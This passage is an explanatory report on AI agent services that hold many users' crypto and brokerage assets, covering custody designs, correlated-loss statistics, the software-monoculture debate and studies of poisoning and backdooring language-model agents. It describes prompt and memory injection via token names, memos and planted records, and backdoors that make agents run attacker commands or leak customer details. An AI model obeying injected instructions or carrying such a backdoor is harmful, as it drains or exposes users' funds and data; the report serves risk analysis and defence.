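# When one AI system controls many users' assets: poisoning, compromise and rapid loss

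## How one AI system comes to control many accounts

An agent service is an AI-driven service that can move the assets of many users. It may trade shares or cryptocurrency, buy things or sign transactions on their behalf. A large language model, a program trained on text, reads a request in plain English and works out the steps to fulfil it. Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, and Robinhood, an American retail broker, released products for such agents in the first half of 2026. Each user has a separate account, but the accounts depend on much of the same infrastructure, so one fault or successful attack there may affect all of them, which engineers call a common-cause failure.

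### From a message to a settled trade

Suppose a user types "swap 1 ETH for USDC" to exchange one ether, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain, for a token that tracks the dollar. *SoK* (Romandini, Mazzocca and colleagues, 2025), a survey of AI agents for blockchains, uses nearly the same example and describes four layers of software that such a request passes through. An application turns the sentence into a structured request, an agent layer plans what to do, an interaction layer builds the transaction and obtains a signature, and the blockchain executes it.

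Each user writes their own request, but almost everything that processes it also serves other users. The service puts a system prompt before the request, a set of standing instructions that the operator normally writes once for everybody. The model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, are also the same for everyone who uses that model. Many operators do not run the model themselves and send each call through a gateway, which relays it to one or more model vendors. Bankr, a crypto-trading agent, offers such a gateway. BrowserAct's *bankr*, a third-party catalogue entry, describes it as separate from the trading wallet, so payment for model calls is kept apart from trading funds. However, a gateway still carries all its users' prompts and the model's answers, and whoever controlled it could rewrite either.

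The model then plans the swap. It may look up the user's earlier trades in its memory, fetch a price and choose an exchange. Each user's memory should be private, but a single database often holds everyone's, and some of its contents, such as news and market data, are the same for all users. The tools are mostly shared too. One price feed and one connection to each exchange can serve every account, often over the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to outside software. Some designs include a check at this point. Romandini and colleagues cite ElizaOS, an agent framework that scores the risk of a proposed transaction and blocks it if the score falls below a set level of trust.

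At this point the agent has produced only an unsigned transaction, which the network would ignore. A signer must make it valid using the private key, the secret number that controls the account. MetaMask's *Design server wallets for AI agents with ERC-8004* (2025), written by the developer team of a widely used crypto wallet, describes one such signer. The agent's software signs its request with an agent key, which only proves who sent it. The request then goes into a trusted execution environment, a sealed compartment of a server with no outside network connection and no permanent storage. Software inside verifies the agent key, checks the request against a set of rules, signs the transaction with the private key, and returns only the signature and a record of the decision.

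In this scheme, each account has its own key, but all accounts share the compartment and its code. They may also share rules. Privy, which supplies wallet infrastructure to developers, tells them they can attach one policy to every wallet so that each agent in a fleet works under the same controls. This is convenient, but it also means that a mistake in the policy affects every account.

Once it has a signature, the service sends the transaction to the blockchain, where a smart contract (a program stored on the chain) takes the ether from the user's address and delivers the USDC. This again changes the user's own balance.

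Software updates can affect all of these steps. According to Coinbase's *Agentic Wallet CLI* documentation, developers enable their agents to send, trade and pay by installing ready-made "skills" from one public code repository. A faulty or malicious release there could reach every agent that installs it, whichever model the agent runs on.

### Who holds the keys

Custody means holding the keys or credentials that control an asset. In *Using MCP with Web3*, an architect's guide published by Google Cloud, Delaroche (2025) says the practicality of blockchain agents depends on who hosts the agent and who holds the private key. He starts from the premise that most cryptocurrency users will never run their own secure server, so somebody else will host the agent for them.

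In the simplest arrangement, the service holds the keys. According to the developer documentation of Base, the blockchain on which many such agents trade, Bankr stores and manages the keys and exposes wallet actions as skills that an agent can call. Privy's version for fully autonomous agents assigns ownership of the wallet to an authorisation key in the developer's backend, and the agent then transacts without asking the user. A compromised model in this position could by itself order any transaction that the service's rules allow. If the rules are loose, it could drain an account, which means removing most or all of its assets without authorisation. It would normally reach only the account whose request it is handling, but other accounts are at risk if the same corruption is present when their requests arrive.

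A second arrangement gives the agent its own key and an allowance. The user sends a fixed sum from a personal wallet to the agent's address, and the agent can spend until the balance runs out. According to the documentation of TON, another blockchain, the agent never controls the owner's main wallet but has complete control of its own, so owners should deposit only what they are prepared to risk. A compromised model could lose the whole allowance and nothing more. This caps each user's loss but not the total across users. Delaroche points out that the host becomes custodian of everybody's delegated funds, and that those balances would be a primary target if attackers broke into the platform.

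With delegated signing, the user still owns the wallet but permits the service to authorise some transactions. Privy implements this by adding a key on the developer's server as an extra signer, which has its own policies and can act while the user is offline. A compromised model could do anything the permission allows at any time, and because the permission applies to the user's own wallet, a carelessly set permission exposes more than an allowance would. Delaroche prefers a stricter variant in which the agent only drafts the transaction and the user signs it in a wallet pop-up. A compromised model then has to get the user to sign a bad transaction before it can move anything, which may not be very hard. Delaroche notes that even without an attacker, an agent could get a simple token purchase wrong by selling instead of buying, setting the wrong tolerance for price changes, or buying a different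 token with a similar name.

Brokers and card issuers give the agent a credential that lets it place orders or make purchases, with no private key involved. Robinhood (2026), announcing its service in May, described a dedicated trading account, where the agent can use only the money the customer deposits, and a virtual card with a spending limit set by the customer. A compromised model could put the whole trading balance into bad trades. It could also spend up to the card limit, unless the customer had switched on approval for each purchase. Robinhood describes no power to transfer cash elsewhere, but a thief could still take money by instructing the agent to overpay for something the thief is selling.

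### Corrupting the decision, stealing the key

An attacker can try to misuse any of these arrangements by changing what the model decides. One way is poisoning, which means corrupting the training data or the weights so that the model later behaves as the attacker wants. *SoK* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of security in agentic commerce, gives the example of an agent that its developers trained further on financial data. Somebody with influence over that data could plant a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only with a chosen trigger. The agent might then always buy a particular token when a certain phrase appears in the market news, but trade normally on most other inputs.

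Prompt injection requires no access to training. The attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads, and the model follows them as if its user had given them. In finance, this material includes news articles, social media posts, token names, contract descriptions and the memo fields of transactions. An agent might well consult several of these before making the swap described above. Memory injection plants false records in an agent's stored memory so that later sessions act on them. Mao and colleagues describe one attacker who submits a transaction solely so that the agent will index its description, and another who words a false record so that the agent's memory search ranks it above genuine ones. The agent's behaviour may then shift gradually, which makes the tampering hard to notice.

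An attacker who steals a private key does not need the model. The thief can sign on another computer, bypassing any rules the legitimate signer enforces, and switching off the agent does not stop the theft. After poisoning or injection, the legitimate signer still produces the signature, so its rules still apply and the operator can stop the losses by switching off the agent.

The line between the two is easy to cross in a badly built system. Base warns developers against letting an agent generate its own private key in conversation, because the key then sits in the prompt history, where logs and intermediate software can leak it. A corrupted decision can in that case hand over the key itself. Credentials short of the private key can also be worth stealing. In MetaMask's 2025 design, the holder of an agent key may request an encrypted copy of the account key and decrypt it with the same agent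 key, if the policy permits export. Bankr, according to BrowserAct, has endpoints that sign messages and submit raw transactions with no AI processing, so a thief with a suitable access credential would presumably have no need to deceive the model. (Bankr has since had losses of its own.)

The number of accounts an attack reaches depends on what it corrupts. Poisoned weights are present in every session that runs on the model. An injected instruction affects the sessions that read it, so one in a user's inbox may reach only that user's account, while one in a token description may reach thousands of agents. A false memory can reach every account that shares the memory store. A stolen key opens one account, unless the thief gets into the place where the service stores all its keys.

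The evidence for these routes is uneven. Mao and colleagues list three works that directly support the route from an injected prompt to an unwanted transaction. They list one for the route from a corrupted model to a failure of authorisation, and they class that route among the more speculative in their survey.

### Getting the money back

A card payment passes through the cardholder's bank, the card network and the merchant's bank, each of which keeps its own ledger. If the cardholder disputes a charge, their bank can reverse it on its ledger without the recipient's consent and settle the dispute with the merchant's side afterwards.

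No institution can reverse an ordinary blockchain transfer. Romandini and colleagues explain that a blockchain works without a trusted central authority. Every participant keeps a copy of the ledger, and each block of transactions carries a cryptographic fingerprint that ties it to the previous block. Undoing a settled transfer would mean rewriting the later blocks and getting the network to accept the new version. In practice, the money usually comes back only if the recipient returns it. The issuers of some dollar tokens can freeze them at a given address, and an exchange can hold a suspicious deposit, but only if somebody acts before the thief converts the tokens into something else.

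Share trading falls between these cases. An executed order normally stands, because an unconnected person may have taken the other side, but the shares or cash remain in an account at the broker, which can refuse a withdrawal. A firm that can reverse a payment may still choose not to. Robinhood says its staff will compare what a customer asked the agent to do with what the agent did, and will help resolve disputes, but its terms make the customer bear all the risk of orders the agent places.

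### How much agents may do alone

Mao and colleagues sort financial agents into four levels of autonomy:

- Level 0, advisory: the agent analyses and recommends, and people take every action.
- Level 1, supervised: the agent proposes and carries out transactions of types that people have approved in advance, within strict limits, and people decide the exceptions.
- Level 2, delegated: the agent carries out a broad range of transactions within a policy, and people review its work from time to time.
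- Level 3, fully autonomous: the agent runs a portfolio or a financial operation with no human oversight of single transactions, and people set only goals and constraints.

The survey concentrates on Levels 2 and 3, where an agent can sign without a person checking its decision first. The scale measures how freely an agent can act but doesn't count the accounts it controls, so an agent with one owner and a service with a hundred thousand customers can both be rated Level 2.

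### What is on offer in late 2026

Robinhood's customers could at first only connect an outside agent, such as the coding assistants Claude Code and Codex. By the autumn they could also run one inside the Robinhood app. According to Robinhood's product page, *Put institutional power to work*, they choose a model, fund a separate account and review each trade before the agent places it. Approvals are on by default, so the agent is closely supervised unless the customer turns them off. A feature that lets the agent trade continuously or on a schedule was still "coming soon" at the end of October. Robinhood says on the same page that it does not control, supervise or audit the third-party agents that customers authorise.

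In its second-quarter results, Robinhood (2026) reported that nearly 100,000 customers had opened agentic accounts by late July and that these held over $100 million, or roughly $1,000 each. On the company's 27 October call, chief executive Vlad Tenev put the total above $250 million, according to a Chinese transcript, 金融界's *Robinhood(HOOD.US)Q3电话会* (2026). Robinhood's customers held nearly $400 billion on the platform, so agents had access to less than 0.1% of that. Customers choose among several models, so each model controls only part of the agents' share.

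Coinbase's wallets are for developers who already have an agent and want to give it money. *Introducing Agentic Wallets* (Reppel and Nickerson, 2026), the company's launch post, describes an agent that finds a better return at 3 a.m. and moves the funds without asking for approval, because its owner has already set the permissions. This is Level 2 in Mao and colleagues' terms. The private keys stay on Coinbase's infrastructure, where the model can't access them, and the owner can cap spending per session and per transaction. A one-line command swaps five USDC for ether. The post reports over 50 million transactions, but that figure counts all use of x402, a protocol for payments between machines, and doesn't show how many people use the wallets or how much money the wallets hold.

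MetaMask's Agent Wallet also keeps keys on a server in its main mode. MetaMask's documentation page *Architecture* describes a service that may simulate a transaction, scan it for known threats and check it against the owner's policy. If the policy requires a second approval or the scan flags the transaction, the owner must approve it by phone or email before it can proceed. MetaMask covers losses of up to $10,000 a month on eligible transactions that its checks have passed as safe. Blockaid, a scanning company, supplies the threat scan, so the scanner is another component that many accounts share.

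Coinbase and MetaMask both describe these wallets as self-custodial, although the keys are on company servers. Circle, the issuer of USDC, splits the key to each of its agent wallets into two shares and says it cannot move funds without the user's authorisation. These assurances cover what the company could do with the money, but not what happens when the user's agent has been corrupted and sends the signer a properly formed request.

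Coinbase and MetaMask give no totals for users or assets in these documents, and nobody appears to publish an industry-wide figure for the assets that agent services control. The few available figures are small and uncertain. Mao and colleagues repeat an estimate, which they call unaudited, that agents on one platform, Virtuals, have paid each other over $3 million without escrow or verification. They also found that several of the protocols meant to carry such payments were still drafts or research proposals in early 2026. Robinhood's quarter of a billion dollars is therefore a minimum for the assets AI agents can reach, and the total could be many times larger.

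## Theory: why shared control changes the size of losses

Suppose an agent service holds 100,000 accounts of $2,000 each, or $200 million in total, a little less than Robinhood's customers had given their agents by October 2026. Suppose also that a thief has a 0.1% chance of draining any given account in a year. That probability determines the average annual loss but is almost no guide to how bad a year could be, because that depends on whether the accounts are drained separately or together.

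### The same average, a different spread

When accounts fail separately, a theft from one makes a theft from another no more likely. If each of N accounts has a chance p of being robbed in a year, the service should expect to lose Np accounts a year. With 100,000 accounts and a chance of 0.001, that is 100 accounts, or $200,000 at $2,000 per account.

The standard deviation measures how much a typical year differs from this average. Its square, the variance, is p(1 − p) for one account, and the variances of independent accounts add up. The number of drained accounts therefore has a standard deviation of √(Np(1 − p)), which is almost exactly 10 accounts, or $20,000. In about two years out of three, the loss will be between $180,000 and $220,000.

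Suppose instead that one shared component, such as the signer, has a 0.1% yearly chance of a failure that empties every account. The expected loss is 0.001 × $200 million = $200,000, the same as before, but the service loses either nothing or all $200 million. If v is the balance of one account, the standard deviation of the loss is Nv√(p(1 − p)), or about $6.3 million.

Dividing this by the figure for separate accounts, v√(Np(1 − p)), gives √N. The balance and the yearly chance cancel, so the ratio depends only on the number of accounts, and for 100,000 accounts it is about 316. Separate thefts partly average out, so the spread of their total losses grows with the square root of the number of accounts, while the spread from a shared failure grows in proportion to the number of accounts.

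| | Accounts fail separately | Accounts fail together |
|---|---|---|
| Expected yearly loss | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| Standard deviation | about $20,000 | about $6.3 million |
| Chance of a year with no loss | practically zero | 99.9% |
| Chance of losing over $300,000 in a year | about one in a million | 0.1% |
| Chance of losing all $200 million in a year | practically zero | 0.1% |

Real services fall somewhere between the two columns. If ρ is the correlation between the losses of any two accounts, the variance for separate accounts is multiplied by 1 + (N − 1)ρ. A correlation of only 0.01 multiplies the variance by about 1,000 and raises the standard deviation from $20,000 to about $630,000. The small shared part of a service's risk can therefore cause most of its bad years, even when most of the risk is separate.

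### Who can afford to pay

A customer's own odds are the same in both columns. The difference falls on whoever has promised to make good the loss.

A reserve of $300,000, or $3 per customer, would run out about once in a million years if accounts fail separately. But if they fail together, it would pay each customer only $3 of the $2,000 they had lost. Covering that loss would take a reserve close to the full $200 million, or about another dollar set aside for every dollar customers deposit.

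The size of a shared risk is also hard to estimate from experience. A service where thefts happen separately sees about a hundred a year and would soon notice if the rate doubled. A service with a 0.1% annual chance of total loss has a 99% chance of going ten years without one, and if the true risk were ten times higher, the chance would still be 90%. Showing with 95% confidence that the annual risk is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 years without a total loss. Anyone pricing this risk therefore has to rely on judgement about the design.

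Insurance can spread the loss over many services. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 services like this one. It should expect one total loss a year on average, and two or more in about a quarter of years. It therefore needs several hundred million dollars of capital, which makes the business possible, but not if the services fail together. Hammond, Chan and colleagues point out in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) that the most capable models are so expensive to build that a few will probably power many agents, which would then share vulnerabilities and ways of failing. An insurer might therefore cover two seemingly unrelated services that run on the same model and file claims in the same week.

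Promises to reimburse have the same weakness. A start-up can easily refund a hundred customers a year, but it would be insolvent if all its customers claimed on the same day. A large broker or exchange might be able to pay $200 million out of its other business. A limit on each claim doesn't help much. MetaMask's cover of up to $10,000 a month, for example, is well above the $2,000 each customer here would claim. A fleet-wide limit on the total that may leave all accounts in a given time would reduce the $200 million itself.

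### One attack, many accounts

The example so far has kept the chance of theft at 0.1% however the accounts are arranged, but thieves choose their targets. Breaking into a single account yields at most $2,000, so a break-in that costs more than that loses money even if it succeeds. Spending $1 million to attack the whole service is worthwhile for a thief if the attack has more than a 0.5% chance of success. If the thief could keep only a tenth of the money after laundering it, the attack would need more than a 5% chance, which may still be tempting.

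Fred Schneider and Ken Birman discuss this incentive in *Homogeneous Enclave Software Vs Controlled Heterogeneous Enclave Software* (2008), their report on a workshop about the US Air Force's plan to run nearly identical software on all its desktop computers. They were wary of a related plan to put many servers on one machine under a single controlling program, because an attacker who took over that program would control every server on the machine. They called this a "high-payoff compromise", and the signer of an agent service is in much the same position as that program. They also expected that once the Air Force had a uniform system, attackers would spend less time looking for badly configured machines and more time looking for flaws in the common software.

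Small accounts are safer only from attacks that take separate work for each victim. Sending a fraudulent message to 100,000 people takes little more work than sending it to one, and separately owned accounts can all be compromised at once if their owners use the same faulty wallet app.

Each new customer adds $2,000 to what a thief can steal, which strengthens the incentive to attack and slightly raises the risk for every existing customer. Customers have no reason to take this into account when they sign up.

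### The monoculture argument

In farming, a monoculture is a field planted with a single variety, which a single disease can wipe out. *CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003) applied the idea to Microsoft, which then had 94% of the American market for consumer desktop software. Seven security specialists wrote the report, and the trade association that published it had already warned, during Microsoft's antitrust trial, that the company's dominance was dangerous.

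Their main evidence was the worms Nimda and Slammer, programs that copied themselves from one Windows machine to the next. The worms spread fast because the next computer was probably running the same software. Their paper distinguished redundancy from diversity. Spare copies of a system protect it well against random faults. But if one attack works on every copy, more copies don't help, and only systems that differ from each other will limit the damage.

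This part of the monoculture argument is about theft and sabotage, and it closely fits an agent service. The service may be more vulnerable than the Windows users were, because a corrupted signer already has authority over every account, while a worm has to travel between computers and somebody may block it on the way.

In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) ask whether a shared algorithm can do harm even when nothing has gone wrong. In their model, two firms each hire one person. Each firm can rank the candidates itself or use a common algorithm that is more accurate than its own ranking. The firms choose in random order, and each hires its top-ranked remaining candidate. If both use the algorithm, the second firm hires the runner-up from the same list, whose mistakes have already affected the first choice. Its own ranking would have given it an independent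 opinion about who was best.

They prove that, under two fairly mild conditions on how the rankings err, there is some level of accuracy at which this loss outweighs the benefit of the better algorithm. At that level, each firm does better by adopting the algorithm whatever its rival does, yet the people hired are worse on average than if both firms had relied on their own judgement.

The result concerns the quality of decisions, and the model has no attacker. An agent service could cause a similar problem in ordinary trading, without any theft, if it gave all its customers the same mistaken view of a token. The complaint that one algorithm may shut the same job applicant out of every firm is also about fairness, not theft. Kleinberg and Raghavan mention the danger that matters here, that everyone using one algorithm may fail at once in adverse conditions, but they treat it as already familiar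 and prove nothing about it.

Later work on hiring is fairly reassuring. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) proves a tight bound on the welfare lost in such a market and concludes that monoculture there does not seem to pose a grave risk. That conclusion doesn't carry over to theft, because two firms that share a poor ranking still hire somebody, while a drained account has nothing left in it.

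### The case for one well-guarded service

Geer and colleagues' own account gives one reason not to apply their argument to a hosted service. They wrote that a society can concentrate skilled people around a few unique and valuable systems, and that such systems generally do not suffer unmitigated failures. They saw the danger at the edge of the network, among ordinary users who are not security experts and shouldn't have to be. A professionally run signer is more like one of the systems with skilled staff, while 100,000 people looking after their own keys are the ordinary users at the edge.

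In *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture*, Bruce Schneier (2010) thought the report he had co-written had underrated the drawbacks of diversity, since one system that experts have locked down is far more secure than two that less expert staff have configured. He also thought that a little diversity helps very little. The example supports this, because splitting the service into two halves that fail separately lowers the standard deviation only from $6.3 million to about $4.5 million, while the chance that at least one half fails in a given year doubles to 0.2%. Cutting the standard deviation to a tenth would take a hundred parts that fail separately.

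Schneier also observed that the Storm worm reached at most 10 million of more than a billion possible victims, because computers with the same software still differ in their firewalls, settings and updates. This point applies less to an agent service, where accounts behind a single signer have no such differences to protect them.

The Air Force workshop favoured uniformity, at least for the near term. Schneider and Birman distinguish configuration attacks, which exploit a mistake in how somebody set up a machine, from technology attacks, which exploit a flaw in the software. They believed that configuration mistakes were the overwhelming source of vulnerability, and that a single expert-built setup would remove many of them. In a diverse fleet, at least one machine is almost certain to be badly configured. They admitted that they had no data on how common the different attacks were. Software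 flaws would remain even with a single setup, and for those they recommended automatic random changes to each copy of a program, so that an attack written for one copy would usually crash another.

Wallet users often make configuration mistakes, such as storing a recovery phrase in an email account or approving a contract they haven't read. Suppose that users on their own lose 1% of accounts a year and that the shared service has a 0.1% chance each year of losing everything. Average annual losses would be $2 million for users on their own and $200,000 for the service, including the risk of total loss. Over a century, the service would have roughly a one in ten chance of total loss, while users on their own would almost certainly lose about $200 million if they kept replacing what they lost.

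A central operator can also repair every account at once, while individual users may take months to install an update. But a bad update reaches every account just as quickly. Hammond and colleagues therefore suggest releasing changes gradually, although gradual release delays urgent repairs. An operator has to decide case by case whether the known flaw is more dangerous than the untested fix.

*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) is the most thorough defence of shared algorithms. It deals mainly with hiring, and its strongest reply to the critics is that the number of jobs is fixed, so if every firm uses one algorithm, this may change who is unemployed but not how many people are. The number of theft victims isn't fixed in this way, because a thief who has drained one account can go on to drain the next. Hedden and Raghavan recognise that their reply depends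 on scarcity. Every film award jury could honour the same actor, for example, and they accept that a shared ranking would probably exclude more people in that case.

Their discussion of gaming, where a candidate raises a score without becoming any better, is more relevant to attackers. In a model they cite, candidates gain most from gaming when there is only one test to beat. They reply that when firms use different tests, a candidate may pick one firm and game its test. A thief could do the same, but with ten equal services could take only $20 million instead of $200 million. They also suggest merging many algorithms into one that averages their scores, which would be harder to fool. For an agent service, this would mean having several models judge each transaction, which helps only if the models don't all make the same mistake.

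Hedden and Raghavan also note that bias may be easier to find and correct when every outcome depends on one algorithm. An attack on a service is probably also easier to find and correct when there is only one set of records to watch. They mention computer security itself only in a footnote, where they say that analogies similar to the farming one hold. Their paper gives good reason to doubt that shared algorithms are unfair or inaccurate in general, but it barely addresses the possibility that one attack empties every account.

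### How much safer the shared service must be

Let p be the yearly chance of losing an account that its owner keeps separately, and q the yearly chance that the shared service loses everything. If N users each hold assets worth v, the expected yearly losses are Nvp with separate accounts and Nvq with the shared service. These are equal when q = p, that is, when the service is as safe as the typical user. Comparing p with q is right for customers who will get no refund in either case and who care only about their own odds.

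Keeping the year-to-year spread of losses the same requires a far safer service. The standard deviations are roughly v√(Np) for separate accounts and Nv√q for the service, and they are equal when q = p/N. In the example, that means one total loss in 100 million years. The service would have to be 100,000 times safer than its users, which no operator could credibly claim.

A firm that has promised refunds falls between these extremes. One textbook rule for pricing insurance adds a charge proportional to the standard deviation of losses. If the charge is 10 cents per dollar of standard deviation, the separate accounts cost about $202,000 a year to cover. The shared service costs the same when q is about 0.0085%, so it has to be roughly 12 times safer than its users. At 50 cents per dollar, it has to be about 230 times safer. These charges are illustrative, but they show how quickly the required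 safety rises once somebody has to cover the whole sum.

All these figures are yearly chances of losing the money, and a large service attracts more attempts to steal it. Suppose an ordinary user faces one serious attempt every ten years, and each attempt has a 1% chance of working, which gives the 0.1% yearly risk in the example. If the service faces 100 serious attempts a year, each must have no more than about a 1 in 100,000 chance of working to keep the yearly risk at 0.1%. The service therefore has to be about 1,000 times harder to break into on each attempt just to be as safe as its users would be on their own. A specialised provider might well manage that against attacks on stored keys, because it can use hardware and procedures that no private person has. It's less clear that a provider could manage it against prompt injection, because its model has to read much the same untrusted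 text as anybody else's.

### Whether cryptocurrency creates new kinds of harm

The calculations above assume that stolen money never comes back. If a broker could stop or reverse 95% of the transfers, a total failure would cost $10 million instead of $200 million, and the standard deviation would fall from $6.3 million to about $320,000. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2026) lists possible irreversibility as one of four features of systemic risk, along with the scale of the damage, collective harm beyond the sum of individual losses, and complexity.

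Marino and Juels (2025), in *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors of AI Harm*, go further. They claim that agents with access to cryptocurrency can do kinds of harm that agents with ordinary money cannot. They name three:

- Autonomy: no bank or government can easily halt the agent's transactions or undo them afterwards.
- Anonymity: an address on a blockchain does not reveal who, or what, is behind it.
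- Automaticity: a smart contract pays out by itself, so an agent can hire strangers who have no reason to trust it.

In one example, an owner tells an agent to increase its holdings and the agent sets up a pyramid scheme as a smart contract. Nobody can delete the contract, so it may keep collecting money from victims after the agent is switched off.

Most of this is about harm that an agent does to outsiders. A thief who robs an agent's customers benefits from irreversible transfers and anonymous addresses, but has little need for automatic payments to strangers. A hosted agent service is also much easier to stop than the agents Marino and Juels worry about most, because its operator is a known company that can shut its agents down. The thief may already have the money by then, however.

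When an AI agent controls assets on a blockchain, a misread sentence can cause an irreversible loss without anyone having approved the payment. Some of this risk exists without the AI, since a thief who steals an exchange's private keys can already make anonymous, irreversible transfers. An injected instruction can also make an agent spend its owner's money by card, but the bank may be able to return it. Marino and Juels cite an agent called Lobstar Wilde, which tried to tip somebody $100 and sent tokens worth $450,000, and another, AIxbt, which lost $100,000 worth of ether to an injected command. People have long made similar payment mistakes and been tricked into sending money.

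The two authors anticipate the objection that these are "well-known blockchain harms with a new executor". They reply that agents can operate at great scale, make errors, and pursue intermediate goals that nobody gave them. That is a fair answer for an agent that sets up a fraud on its own. For theft from customers, it shows at most that an old kind of loss could become more frequent. The paper gives individual cases but no rates to compare with those for human traders or ordinary trading software.

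The loss isn't always final, either. Marino and Juels acknowledge that token freezes and exchange controls can reduce the harm, and add that Ethereum's participants once rolled back a theft. A thief with $200 million also has to move far more money through exchanges than one with $2,000, so the larger theft is easier to notice and gives token issuers and exchanges a stronger reason to act.

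## Experiments on poisoning a model before it is deployed

If all the accounts in a service depend on one model, a fault in that model's training affects all of them. In October 2025, researchers from the AI company Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published a large experiment on planting such a fault deliberately, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues). They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (weights), and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each poisoned document began normally, then contained a trigger phrase followed by gibberish.

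With 250 documents, models of all four sizes learned to write gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. The attack failed with 100. Souly and colleagues found that success depended on the number of poisoned documents rather than their share of the training data. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training data for the smallest model and only 0.00016% for the largest, yet the attack worked about equally well on both. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make large models harder to poison because they train on more data.

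A backdoor that makes a model write gibberish could stop a trading agent from working, but it wouldn't let an attacker steal anything. The researchers chose this backdoor because they could measure it without training the models further. They did not test whether it would survive the training that turns a raw model into an assistant, or whether so few documents could teach an agent to take a harmful action.

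### Text from the public web

Pre-training, the first and longest stage of training, uses text that developers collect from across the web, so anyone whose pages are collected can insert poisoned text. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text, or about 0.27% of one common training set. Every service that runs on the finished model would inherit any fault the poisoned text caused. Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Malice in Agentland*, warn that one compromised base model could affect thousands of deployments, but they give no count.

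A year after the gibberish experiment, Hu, Hu and colleagues tested whether poisoned web text could make an agent do something harmful (*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, 2026). They trained three models from scratch on 100 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), of which 0.1% came from poisoned documents. They then used only clean data to train each model as an agent that carries out requests by running commands on a computer. The backdoor was a command that downloads a program from the attacker and runs it, so the attacker could replace the program at any time without altering the model again.

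The experiments tested two triggers. One was any file path containing a particular company's name, which would appear naturally on that company's machines. The other was a string of rare characters, which the attacker would have to place in something the agent reads. The table shows the share of test prompts on which the agent produced the command at least once in 32 tries.

| Model size (parameters) | Company name in a file path | Rare characters |
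|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

The success rate on a single try can be much lower. An agent that produced the command on only 8% of tries would still score about 93% on this measure. Hu and colleagues argue that 32 tries are realistic because a deployed agent encounters the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. But for an agent service, each account is effectively one try, so the single-try rate is a better guide to the total loss. At 8%, one appearance of the trigger would affect about 8,000 of 100,000 accounts.

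The 0.1% of poisoned text came to about 500,000 documents. With only 2,500, the largest model produced the command on 1.4% of prompts containing the rare characters, in a single training run. These documents were short, so the 2,500 held roughly as much text as the 250 in the earlier experiment. That amount of poison reliably caused gibberish in the earlier experiment but only occasionally caused a harmful command in this one, so the figure of 250 documents shouldn't be applied to theft. The file-path trigger might have worked better, but Hu and colleagues did not try it with so few documents. Success also rose with model size, and the leading commercial models are far larger than any they trained.

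### Training examples for agents

Before using a model as an agent, developers usually fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. Data suppliers, contractors and the owners of public datasets can all poison these examples. The resulting fault would affect only models trained on them, probably far fewer than poisoned web text could affect. But an agent service might well run all its accounts on one such model.

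Boisvert and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on about 4,000 records of customer service work for a simulated shop. In the poisoned records, a trigger was followed by an action that sent the customer's details to an attacker. The attack never worked with 40 poisoned records, worked 1% of the time with 80, and worked 97% of the time with 100. On an agent trained to browse the web, the attack needed at least 225 poisoned records out of 45,000 to have any effect, and it worked 99% of the time with 454. With 200 poisoned records, the attack worked almost every time on models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, but less than half the time on a model with 3 billion.

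The poisoned agents completed about as many tasks as clean ones, partly because leaking a customer's details doesn't interfere with the task. In a variant where the triggered agent went to the attacker's website instead, the attack worked 69% of the time, but the agent finished only 5% of its tasks. A backdoor that made a small extra payment while completing the user's trade would probably be harder to notice than the website variant because, like the leak, it would still let the agent finish its task.

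### Learning from another model

Many developers now save money by having a powerful model, the teacher, carry out tasks and then training a cheaper student model on the records. Anyone who runs a website or tool that the teacher uses can interfere with this process. Boisvert and colleagues hid instructions in such websites and tools. The teacher followed them, and the resulting records went into the student's training data, so the attacker didn't need access to that data. The trained student followed the same instructions on every shop task and 92% of web tasks, compared with 17% and 41% for a student without this training.

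The trigger in this experiment was the injected instruction itself, so the experiment shows that poisoned records can make an agent much more vulnerable to prompt injection. This is a weaker result than showing that they can plant a secret trigger. A careful developer could also find the malicious actions by reading the records.

Reading the records may not be enough if the student can pick up traits that are not visible in them. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes experiments in which Cloud and colleagues told a teacher model to be obsessed with cats, then had it continue sequences of numbers. A student trained only on those numbers sometimes showed a preference for cats too. Cloud and colleagues found the effect in several OpenAI models and a small open model, and another team found it in a Google model. The paper attributes the effect to LoRA, a fine-tuning method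 that trains a small add-on instead of all the weights, so it may not occur with other methods. A preference for cats is also very different from making a payment when a trigger appears.

### Downloaded models and altered files

A developer can also download a model whose weights are public and build an agent on it. The publisher, or anyone who altered the file afterwards, could have planted a backdoor. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) lists people who fine-tune, merge or compress models as possible sources, and also mentions compromised download services. A backdoor added after publication affects everyone who uses the altered file or builds a new model from it, but not users of the original file.

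An attacker who can alter the file doesn't need to poison any training data. Researchers have planted backdoors by editing the weights directly, and these can survive later fine-tuning, as Huang, Puri and colleagues note in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026). Operators also often quantise a model, storing its weights with less precision so that it costs less to run, and *AGENTQ* (2026) studies agent backdoors that depend on this step. If a service tests the original file but deploys a quantised copy, the copy may therefore behave differently from the model it tested.

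### Why one trigger could reach every account

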